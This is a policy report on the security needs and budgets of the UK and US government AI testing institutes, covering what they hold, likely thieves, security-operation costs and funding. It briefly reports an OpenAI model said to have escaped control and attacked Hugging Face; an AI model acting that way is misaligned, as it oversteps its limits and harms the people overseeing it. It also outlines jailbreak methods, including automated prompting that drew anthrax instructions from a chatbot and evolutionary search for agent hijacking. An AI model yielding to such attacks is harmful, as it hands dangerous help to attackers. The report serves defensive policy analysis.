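# Can small government AI testing institutes afford serious security? Budgets, staff and buildings

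## What AI testing institutes do and what they must protect

An AI testing institute is a government body that measures what the most capable AI models can do, especially what harm they could help someone cause. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report republished in The Star. The British institute is one of the largest, with roughly 100 employees by that account, though the institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff alone.

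The companies that develop these models, usually called frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cooperate with the institutes voluntarily and often let government staff test a model before the public can use it. The staff therefore learn details about unreleased models, including ways to misuse them, that few people outside the labs know.

### The two main institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on October 26 that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) by Donelan, then technology secretary. The institute launched on November 2. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: testing advanced models, doing safety research,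 and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

On February 14, 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). From then on it covered weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defense ministry's science laboratory. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government divided up the department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out the transfer.

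President Joe Biden established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC News story. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its new mandate, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The center must also assess foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system) and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

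By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts find more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The center's duties hardly changed, and the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI". A June 2026 bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a center at NIST by law, under a fourth name.

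Under both versions of the US mandate, the center leads "unclassified" evaluations, a word that bears directly on security. It is a civilian unit inside a science agency that shares its work with the military and intelligence services. UK AISI has closer ties to its country's intelligence services, at least in personnel. Adam Beaumont, who has led it since 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

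### One evaluation, from access to report

An evaluation starts with an agreement. The US center announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated both, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In March 2026 slides for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) said such agreements provide access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the lab's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they attack the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

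The lab then gives the testers access to the model, frequently in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain that knowledge, which testers cannot measure while it refuses to answer. From then on, the institute holds access credentials (the passwords or digital keys that admit its staff to the model) and knows that an unreleased product exists and roughly how good it is.

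An institute may also hold company secrets, though how many is unclear. UK AISI advertises "privileged access" to the labs' development approaches on its *About* page, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. Both can be true if labs explain their safety methods but withhold their training recipes, in which case the institute holds fewer trade secrets than its own description suggests. Companies and research groups also give the US center private test sets, along with proprietary data to help it track how AI spreads through the economy.

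Institutes must also protect their test questions. The center's newest set, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that experts curated the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explained that such data has to stay private because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores unreliable. Weapons questions must also stay secret because they can reveal dangerous knowledge. A question about the hardest step in making a nerve agent reveals which step is hardest, and the answer key reveals more. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require "very sensitive knowledge".

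Staff then put the questions to the model and set it practical tasks, which can be long for cyberattack. UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The records of these sessions are sensitive because they contain whatever the model produced. Models that are good at this work can also find flaws in real software. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared this ability, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing. Neither institute publishes a list of any unpatched flaws it holds, but a tester who runs such a model against real programs can easily find some.

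A separate team attacks the safeguards. The New York Times article in The Star describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until it produced a materials list and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The US center also has an automated system. It uses evolutionary search, in which a program generates many variants of an attack, keeps those that work best, varies them again and repeats. The system's original target is "agent hijacking", in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent by planting text in a file or email that the agent reads.

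This stage produces working methods for drawing out dangerous abilities in models. The most valuable are universal jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

The institute sends its report to the lab first. The lab responds and tries to fix the faults, but until they are fixed, anyone who obtains the report could use it to misuse a model that may already have many users. Institutes also share findings within government. The US center chairs a task force whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the Pentagon, and its stated goals include distributing findings to national security agencies. UK AISI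 keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. A copy could leak from any recipient, and an institute has little control over their security.

Some results reach the public. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In the United States, the center may now publish less, which would leave it with more unpublished results to protect. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Any such order did not cover everything, because NIST has since announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model also released in June.

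Unlike a single lab, a testing institute accumulates knowledge of the weaknesses in several competing labs' models. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. A single break-in at an institute could therefore expose faults in products across the industry, which makes it a more attractive target than its size would suggest.

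### Access through an interface and possession of weights

How much a thief could take depends above all on where the model runs. Commercial models usually run on the lab's computers, and users send requests through an interface. A tester with this kind of access holds only a key to the model. Someone who steals the key can use the model until the lab notices, but the lab can record every request, limit their number and cancel the key within minutes. The danger is greater when the key opens a version without safeguards, because even a few days of unrestricted use could be valuable to an attacker.

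Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the lab can't monitor its use, and can retrain it to remove any remaining refusals. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy. An institute that held the weights of a leading closed model would need nearly as much protection as the lab needs, because a thief would target whichever of the two was less secure.

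There is little public information about whether the institutes receive model weights or only use models through an interface. Both work with open-weight models, whose weights need no guarding because anyone can download them. UK AISI, for example, has compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on hacking tasks. For closed models, NIST writes that developers "provide" versions with fewer safeguards, which could mean either kind of access, and UK AISI refers only to access. Neither mentions a lab handing over weights, and interface access is enough for all the tests described above.

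One complication is that NIST's agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments. Computer networks for secret material normally have no connection to the open internet, so a lab's ordinary interface would not reach them. Someone would have to install a copy of the model inside, on machines belonging to the government, the lab or a cloud company. The weights would then leave the servers where they are usually kept, though not necessarily for the center's own premises. The NSA is the likelier host, since it has taken a key role in the government's new voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The program's rules might settle the matter, but the White House had not published them a month after completing them in August (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

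### Who would want these things

Losses differ in how far anyone can repair them, and this matters as much as what the thief gains.

| What an institute may hold | What a thief could do with it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Access credentials | Use an unreleased model, perhaps one without safeguards | The lab cancels them |
| Test questions and answers | Train a model to pass; learn which steps toward a weapon worry the government | Experts write a new set, slowly |
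| Methods of defeating safeguards | Get weapons or hacking help from public models | The lab changes the model, if it has a fix |
| Unpatched software flaws | Break into systems that run the software | The maker issues a patch and users install it |
| Unpublished results | Learn what a lab's next model can and cannot do | None, but the value falls after release |
| Company secrets | Copy a lab's methods | None |
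| Closed model weights, if any | Run and retrain the model indefinitely | None |

Foreign intelligence services could use the information in every row of the table. Unpublished results would show a rival state how far American labs have progressed before the labs' customers know. The US center also studies Chinese models, and its files would show the Chinese government which weaknesses the center has found in them. A foreign service might avoid any conspicuous theft so that it can keep reading the files, since an institute that doesn't know of a theft cannot warn the labs.

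Criminals want credentials, software flaws and methods of defeating safeguards because they can use or sell them quickly. They could also use unpublished results for extortion, or to trade shares in a company whose next model performs worse than expected. NIST's slides list targeted phishing (deceptive messages written for one person), AI-driven espionage and supply chain attacks (in which intruders get in through a supplier's software) as growing threats to organizations in general. A small institute that uses many outside tools and partners is exposed to all of these.

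Staff can take secrets without breaking in, because they have legitimate access to the material. Many came from the labs, and some will go back. A few may want to sell what they know, and others may leak out of conviction or carelessly take files to their next employer. The sums involved are large. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion. Knowledge of an unreleased model could be worth a great deal to someone who had kept such a stake.

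The institutes facing these adversaries are one in London with about a hundred people and a smaller one at NIST, which will receive about $10 million this year. The labs can limit what they share, and larger agencies can provide some protection, but the institutes still have to guard their own accounts, files and offices. To do that, they need enough money for a security operation that runs around the clock, the ability to hire and keep trustworthy people to run it, and buildings fit to hold secrets.

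## What a security operation costs and why small bodies pay more per person

A security operation is the people, tools and routines that keep intruders out of an organization, detect those who get in, and stop staff from misusing what they can reach. Many organizations give part of this work to a security operations center, a team that watches computer systems and responds to attacks. In *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the team's role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past the preventive controls. Other people have to build and maintain those controls.

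The UK AI Security Institute's September 2025 job advertisement, *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, lists 14 responsibilities for one post. The institute was setting up its security engineering team at the time, and its cloud systems were largely new, so the list is close to a full list of what a testing institute needs for security from the start.

### The parts of the operation

Identity and access control determines who can open which files and systems. Administrators usually assign permissions to roles instead of named people, so a new biology tester gets the access biology testers need and loses it when they change jobs. UK AISI's engineer builds the tools for this and for managing the passwords and digital keys that programs use to connect to one another. The institute's credentials for unreleased models need the same care.

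Five of the 14 duties concern hardened cloud systems, in which everything the work does not need is closed off. UK AISI rents computing from Amazon Web Services, and the engineer writes templates so that each new system there starts with safe settings. The engineer also sets minimum controls for every account, automatically checks for systems that fall short, isolates the networks on which models run, and governs the use of the specialized chips that run them.

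Checks on software suppliers guard against supply chain attacks. A research team is exposed to these attacks because it installs programs by hundreds of outside developers. The main defense is to accept only files with a digital signature, which shows who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since. UK AISI wants these signatures on models and datasets as well as programs. The engineer's other duty in this area is to make it safe for staff to use outside companies' models, for example by limiting which services the institute's programs may contact.

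Storing model weights and sensitive data securely means encrypting them, giving access only to people who need it for as long as they need it, and keeping a log that reveals tampering. The advertisement mentions "high-capability model weights", so UK AISI evidently expected to store some. These may be the weights of open-weight models that the institute has retrained.

NIST's draft *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), a catalog of defenses against advanced attackers, adds two-person control for the most sensitive actions. CUI is controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Under two-person control, nobody can delete backups or wipe a storage device without a second qualified person. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. The final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified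 Information* by Pillitteri and Ross (2026), came out in May.

Monitoring starts with logs, the records that computers keep of who did what. Software gathers logs from laptops, servers and networks, compares them with rules and raises alerts, and analysts decide which alerts are real. NIST's catalog includes storing logs on a separate machine, where an intruder who controls the original system cannot erase them, and threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders who have not set off any alert. Testing institutes face an unusual difficulty because their staff, and the AI agents they test, run hacking tools as part of the job, so ordinary work can look like an attack. UK AISI's team therefore writes detection rules specifically for model evaluations.

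The team that responds to real alerts needs written procedures, practice in using them, and the authority to shut systems down. At a testing institute, it also needs to know whom to call at each lab to have a stolen key canceled. Afterwards the team reviews what happened, and the engineer's listed duties also include leading or supporting those reviews.

The remaining duties are to coach other teams, protect the institute's own AI tools from malicious instructions, and align its controls with those of DSIT, which was then its parent department. One person could hardly do all of this, and the post is really that of a technical lead. UK AISI was still adding to the team in July 2026, when its job advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* listed eight duties that largely repeat the earlier ones. The institute opened that post to good software engineers who had not specialized in security.

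The 14 duties exclude vetting and physical security, which are also parts of a security operation, because other people handle them. Vetting reduces the chance of hiring someone who will steal or leak. Physical security consists of locks, guards, alarms and cameras. Without these, an intruder could walk up to a machine and bypass much of the other security.

### Why most of the cost is fixed

Some of these costs rise with each employee, since every new hire needs a laptop, software licenses and a background check. Most of the others depend on how many kinds of system an organization runs and how much attackers want its secrets. A set of cloud templates takes about as long to write for 50 researchers as for 500. Two-person control requires at least two qualified people in an office of any size, and more to cover rotations and vacations.

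*Baseline for Security Operations*, from Western Australia's state security operations center (WA SOC), advises public bodies to start with two full-time analysts and add one for every 1,000 to 2,000 staff. By that rule, a body of 100 people needs two analysts and a body of 10,000 needs between seven and 12, so the smaller body has roughly 17 to 29 times as many analysts per employee. The two-analyst minimum is a low estimate because it leaves out policy and compliance staff and takes account of the oversight that WA SOC already provides.

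Uniform security rules also cost small bodies more per person. California requires its state bodies, including the Victim Compensation Board, which helps people with the costs of crime, to have 29 security capabilities. The board had taken on the work for nine of these capabilities with its existing staff. To take on more, it asked in 2023 for four extra posts and $789,000 a year after the first year, GovTech reported.

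Inspections show the pattern even more clearly. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to prove that they protect it. Its cost estimates in the Federal Register (2024) put certification at the program's middle level at $101,752 for a small company and $112,345 for a larger one. The small company pays 91% as much, although it may be a fraction of the size. The outside assessors send it three people instead of five and stay for 120 hours instead of 200, but it has to hire more outside help to prepare. At the top level, the inspection costs a small company an estimated $9,050, compared with $39,021 for a larger one.

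### Staffing one post around the clock

The largest fixed cost is usually the night shift. A post staffed around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time employee working 40 hours a week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, of which perhaps 1,700 remain after vacation, public holidays, illness and training. One post therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700, or about 5.2 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one full-time employee over a year).

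An analyst working alone cannot investigate one alert while watching for the next, and has nobody to approve a drastic step overnight. Keeping two analysts on duty at all times takes 10.3 full-time equivalents (FTE). The trade journal Security Magazine gives nearly the same number from experience, with at least ten people for a center that never closes and three, with some automation, for one that keeps business hours.

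At $350,000 per FTE, the 10.3 FTE needed for monitoring cost about $3.6 million a year. That rate is based on the institutes' budgets and covers pay, benefits, tools and overheads. If the remaining security work takes eight more people, they add $2.8 million, bringing the total to 18.3 FTE and $6.4 million a year. Those eight would be a head of security and one person each for identity, cloud systems, suppliers, data custody, incident response, vetting and physical security.

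Every input is an assumption. The most important are how much monitoring the institute wants and who does it. The table shows their effect with the other eight posts held constant.

| Monitoring arrangement | Monitoring staff (FTE) | Monitoring cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two analysts at all hours | 10.3 | $3.6 million | $6.4 million |
| One analyst at all hours | 5.2 | $1.8 million | $4.6 million |
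| Two analysts, 40 hours a week | 2.4 | $0.9 million | $3.7 million |
| Outside company at all hours, at an assumed $500,000 | 0 | $0.5 million | $3.3 million |

The price per employee matters almost as much. In *Information Security (AB 2135)*, the California Department of Technology asked in 2023 for $1.495 million a year for seven security posts, or about $214,000 each. At that rate, the full 18.3 FTE would cost $3.9 million. The Employment Development Department later asked for $13.8 million a year for 29 posts in *Continuation of Cybersecurity Staffing, Security Audit Logging and Data Security*. That is $476,000 per post, which would bring the total to $8.7 million. The larger request also covered logging and data security, so it is probably the better guide to a cost that includes tools. The assumed $350,000 per post lies between these two rates.

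All of these sums are large for a small institute. The full version, at $6.4 million, would take nearly two thirds of the roughly $10 million that the US center receives this year. In a body the size of UK AISI, it would mean one security employee for every five or six other people. It would cost an organization with 100 staff $64,000 per person, while one with 1,000 could use much the same team for $6,400 per person.

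### Cheaper monitoring and what it gives up

Monitoring systems only during office hours saves the most money with the least trouble, but it leaves them unwatched for more than three quarters of the week. An intruder who gets in on Friday evening has until Monday morning to copy files. For some of the material an institute holds, such as a lab's unpublished results, a response on Monday would be useless.

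Outside companies can provide overnight monitoring for much less because they share their analysts among many clients. WA SOC puts the starting price of a basic service at A$40,000 a year for a body of 50 to 200 people, which is less than a tenth of the cost of one post in the calculation above. The price covers about 200 hours of work, with 120 spent sorting through alerts, at about 15 minutes each, and 80 spent writing better detection rules. Keeping two dedicated analysts on duty at all hours would take 17,520 hours a year and cost A$3.5 million at the same hourly rate of A$200. Outsourcing is cheap mainly because the client gets so few hours of analysts' time. Fifteen minutes is enough to dismiss a false alarm or spot a common virus, but it may not be enough to catch a skilled intruder, who tries to make each step look harmless on its own.

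*To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article by David S, a senior security architect at the NCSC, warned that outside analysts may not understand how a client's systems fit together and may respond more slowly than internal staff. These weaknesses would matter more than usual at an institute whose normal work resembles hacking. An outside company would also gain access to logs that show which models the institute is testing and when, and it would become one more supplier that an attacker could break into.

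David S's main argument is that some organizations can do without a full operations center. If a service consists entirely of ready-made cloud components, the cloud company maintains the underlying machines and fewer kinds of attack are possible. Engineers can set specific alerts for the attacks that remain. They can also block direct access to live systems except in an emergency, when access expires after a set time and colleagues review everything done with it. The team that runs such a service can also monitor it, without separate security staff.

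UK AISI is well placed to follow this advice, since it built its systems recently and in the cloud, and its engineers say they aim to make the secure way of working the easy one. But David S acknowledges that the argument has limits. Laptops, older kinds of system and anything classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British government level, still need monitoring. The approach also suits services that do the same few things every day, while researchers keep building new experiments, which makes normal use much harder for engineers to predict. Good design could therefore reduce the number of analysts an institute needs, but someone will probably still have to answer alerts at night.

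### What organizations of different sizes spend

Spending surveys suggest that security is relatively expensive for small organizations, though less consistently than the arithmetic implies. IANS Research's *How Do You Compare?* (2025) drew on 363 security chiefs at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue. In the smallest companies, with revenue under $50 million, security took 26.1% of IT spending and more than 2% of revenue. In the largest, with revenue above $600 million, it took 11.6% and about 0.6%. The smallest companies had 1.5 security employees per 100 staff, and the largest had 0.9. IANS Research concluded that security costs "don't easily scale down".

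Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* reports almost no such difference. In its 2025 benchmarks, security takes 6.3% of operational technology spending in small organizations, 7.1% in midsize ones, 7.0% in large ones and 6.9% in very large ones. The two surveys measure somewhat different things, but that can hardly explain why the figure for small organizations is 6.3% in one and 26.1% in the other. A likelier reason is that IANS surveyed only security chiefs, and a company with revenue under $50 million that employs one probably cares about security more than most.

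If so, the surveys are compatible. Small organizations that want proper protection pay more per person for it, and the rest keep their spending in proportion by buying less. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, reports that small businesses, small colleges and local governments typically have no security team, and employees with other jobs do the work on the side.

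This limits what an AI testing institute can learn from such averages. They reflect what organizations chose to spend, and most of those organizations worry about criminals who will move on to an easier victim. The smallest companies in the IANS survey had an average security budget of $600,000, which would pay for fewer than two of the posts in the calculation above. The average across all companies surveyed was $3,800 per employee. For an institute of 100 people, the round-the-clock operation would cost about 17 times as much per employee. An institute could spend as much as companies its size and still be almost defenseless against a foreign intelligence service, which chooses its targets for what they hold.

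The Defense Department's estimates are a better comparison because the top level of its program is meant to protect against "advanced persistent threats", attackers with great skill and resources who keep trying for months or years. Contractors at this level need a round-the-clock security operations center and a response team that can deploy within 24 hours. The department estimated that meeting the top level's requirements would cost a larger company $21.1 million once and $4.12 million a year thereafter, and a small one $2.7 million once and $490,000 a year. These estimates exclude the cost of the middle level's ordinary protections, which the department assumed contractors had already paid for.

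The $490,000 estimate for small companies is the strongest evidence that an institute might manage with far less than $6.4 million a year. But it is hard to reconcile with the staffing arithmetic, because it would pay for only 1.4 posts at $350,000 each. Part of the explanation must be that the rule lets analysts work remotely or on call, so a company can meet it with someone who is asleep but can be reached by phone. Contractors may also apply the rules only to an enclave, a separate part of the network that holds all the sensitive material, and leave everything else at a lower standard.

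The program applies to defense contractors, not to the institutes. NIST wrote the underlying catalog for organizations outside the federal government and does not expect agencies to demand every item in it. To get protection at the department's lower price, an institute would still have to work in the same way. It would need to keep test questions, credentials and unpublished results inside a small enclave, even though its researchers use them every day. It would also have to accept that at night the first person to respond to an intruder might have just woken up.

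## What the institutes are given to spend

Congress gives the US center about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). UK AISI has £60 million, or about $80 million. An industry group put the gap higher, at "10x more staff and 10x more funding", in a statement that the Office of Senator Todd Young published in support of a bill.

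UK AISI could pay for the full security operation estimated above, at $6.4 million a year, with 8% of its budget. Official documents and outside analysts put the US center's budget at anywhere from $10 million to $28 million. At the low end, the center would have $3.6 million left after paying for security, enough for about ten employees at $350,000 each and no computing.

### The US center's budget

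The $10 million comes from the appropriation for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. In its statement explaining the law, Congress reserved "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, with "up to" $10 million for the center, Federal Budget IQ reported. The center had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its appropriation stayed flat while it took on a new mandate and carried out most of its evaluations.

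NIST's own starting figure is $11.0 million, $1 million above the congressional minimum. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), uses this figure without explaining the extra million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million for AI research as a whole, which is also $1 million above the minimum Congress set for it. NIST probably added the million from its other laboratory funds.

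The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published an estimate of the center's needs in 2026. It includes the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that the center received over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology improvements at federal agencies. NIST's submission records a $4.3 million transfer in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. If that was the first installment, up to $5.7 million followed in 2026, and the center had slightly more than $15 million that year.

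The loan is of little use for security because it was meant for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, developing best practices and doing related research. Protecting those tools might count as part of building them, but a permanent team of analysts would be hard to justify on those grounds. The two years have also ended, so $15 million is a poor guide to what the center can spend now.

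For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress to expand the center. NIST's slides put the new total at $28.0 million, and IFP puts it at $27 million. The budget submission suggests that the difference is an allowance for inflation. NIST's AI line would rise by $17.0 million, with $16.05 million for expansion and $0.95 million for inflation. The slides add the whole increase to the $11 million base, while IFP adds only the expansion. Since the inflation allowance is for all of NIST's AI research, $27 million may be the better estimate of the center's new total.

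The expansion would create 34 positions. NIST expects them to supply 25 full-time equivalents in 2027, presumably because new employees would arrive during the year. The full security operation needs 18.3 full-time equivalents, so it would take more than half of the new positions. According to the slides, however, the money is for testing American models, analyzing Chinese ones, and assessing the state of AI progress. The slides mention cybersecurity only as a subject for the center to study.

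Congress has not yet decided on the request. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies at the previous year's funding level. This one expires on December 11. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) had been ready since May 15, but Senate appropriators published their draft on November 12, after what McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, called a long delay. Funding levels were still being negotiated as of November 19, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

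Both bills would give NIST far more than the $854 million the president requested, with $1.3 billion in the House bill. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the Senate figure at $1.1 billion and includes AI among the fields NIST should keep at the forefront, but it has no figure for the center. Until Congress agrees on a bill, $10 million is the safest assumption for the center's budget. The delay also makes security harder, because the center can hardly promise a night-shift analyst a permanent job based on a law that expires in December.

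### Why NIST's larger budget is little help

In 2026 Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, 60% more than the year before. Almost all of the increase is $663.2 million that Congress directed to named outside projects. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, lists the University of Kansas Cancer Center and a biomedical research center at Hood College among them. NIST handles this money but cannot spend it on its own laboratories, so the increase adds little that NIST could use to protect a small center. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) leaves such projects out of its budget tables unless otherwise noted.

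| NIST funding ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Outside projects directed by Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Funding for laboratory programs, which include the center, fell 1.6% in the year of the supposed windfall. The president's request would cut it by another 13.6%, and the House bill by slightly more. AI is the only research program that the request would expand. Quantum science would lose $29.5 million, biotechnology $20.4 million, and basic measurement science $52.9 million.

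NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program would also lose $4.5 million, leaving it with $85 million. Even without the cut, the program would be of limited help to the center, because it mainly does research and writes guidance for other organizations. A central office, Information Systems Management, runs NIST's own computer systems. The center benefits from whatever protection this office provides, but the office serves an agency of about 2,500 people, few of whom handle anything as sensitive as an unreleased AI model.

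IFP argues that NIST could still find money for the center by moving it from other laboratory work, and estimates that NIST's leaders can reallocate about 70% of the research account. IFP puts that account at about $1.1 billion, which is more than the laboratories have. Seventy percent of the $729.2 million requested for 2027 is $510 million. Raising the center's budget from $28 million to the $84 million IFP recommends would take 11% of that $510 million. NIST could in principle transfer that much, but the money would come from programs already facing large cuts, and their directors would have good reason to resist.

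Paying for security alone would be much easier. The full $6.4 million operation is less than 1% of NIST's laboratory funding, even at the requested level. NIST could afford it if its leaders considered the center's secrets important enough, but the center does not have that choice with its own budget of $10 million.

### Proposals for more money

Several members of Congress want to give the center a larger budget and a basis in law. The House bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the president requested for 2027. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could grant less.

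The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, considers $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it. At a July hearing, Obernolte repeated that the center would need close to $100 million a year, and White House science director Michael Kratsios agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources."

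These arguments were mostly about how much testing the center can do. Kratsios wanted the money to attract experts who could earn more at private companies. Obernolte cited an OpenAI model that had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. In April, 26 organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center. They discussed research, testing and standards but not protecting what the center holds. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also urged policymakers to give the center more money.

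H.R. 9363 would allow the commerce secretary to study how much funding the center needs and whether it should become a separate agency within the department. That study would be a good time to calculate the cost of security. The cost could rise if the center separated from NIST, because it would have to replace the computer systems, guards and administrative services they now share. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would also write the center into law. Its sponsors reintroduced it in February 2026, MeriTalk reported, after an earlier version cleared a committee in 2024 but did not become law.

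The administration has some funding options that do not require a new law. The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. It would suit security setup costs, such as building a separate network for sensitive files, but not the ongoing salaries of the people who monitor it. Other agencies could also pay the center for evaluations. IFP considers such arrangements too piecemeal to support even a small version of the center, and they would be an especially weak basis for security, which has to continue after a contract ends.

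### UK AISI's budget to 2030

UK AISI has more money and can plan further ahead. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published research budgets that gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The four-year total of £240 million is part of the £2 billion the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

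According to a footnote to the institute's line, the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations," but the budget drops by 9% in cash terms in the first year and then does not rise with prices. If inflation runs at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26, a real cut of 16% from that year's £66 million. At 3% inflation, it will buy what £53.3 million bought, a cut of 19%. The institute can maintain its operations on this budget only if they become cheaper or if some of the £66 million went to one-time costs.

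If its budget stays the same and the cost of each employee rises by 3% a year, an institute that can pay for 100 people in 2026/27 will be able to pay for about 92 in 2029/30. It will still take the same number of analysts to watch a network at all hours, so the institute will have to either cut its testing teams or accept weaker monitoring.

DSIT's overall research budget is due to grow faster than inflation. Of the nine lines in the department's table, only UK AISI's and the contribution to European Union programs are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution falls partly because a temporary guarantee to researchers is ending.

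The government may spend more on the institute than the £60 million. DSIT's plan covers only research and development budgets, so the cost of shared offices, departmental computer systems or vetting could fall under other budgets. DSIT also describes its figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money between years and away from programs that underperform. The plan predates the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which presumably took over the funding along with the staff.

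Even with these uncertainties, a four-year plan is a considerable advantage because it lets UK AISI hire permanent security engineers and sign multi-year contracts. The US center has had $10 million three years in a row, a steadier budget than the annual arguments in Congress might suggest, but it could not know in advance that it would.

### What a properly funded US center would cost

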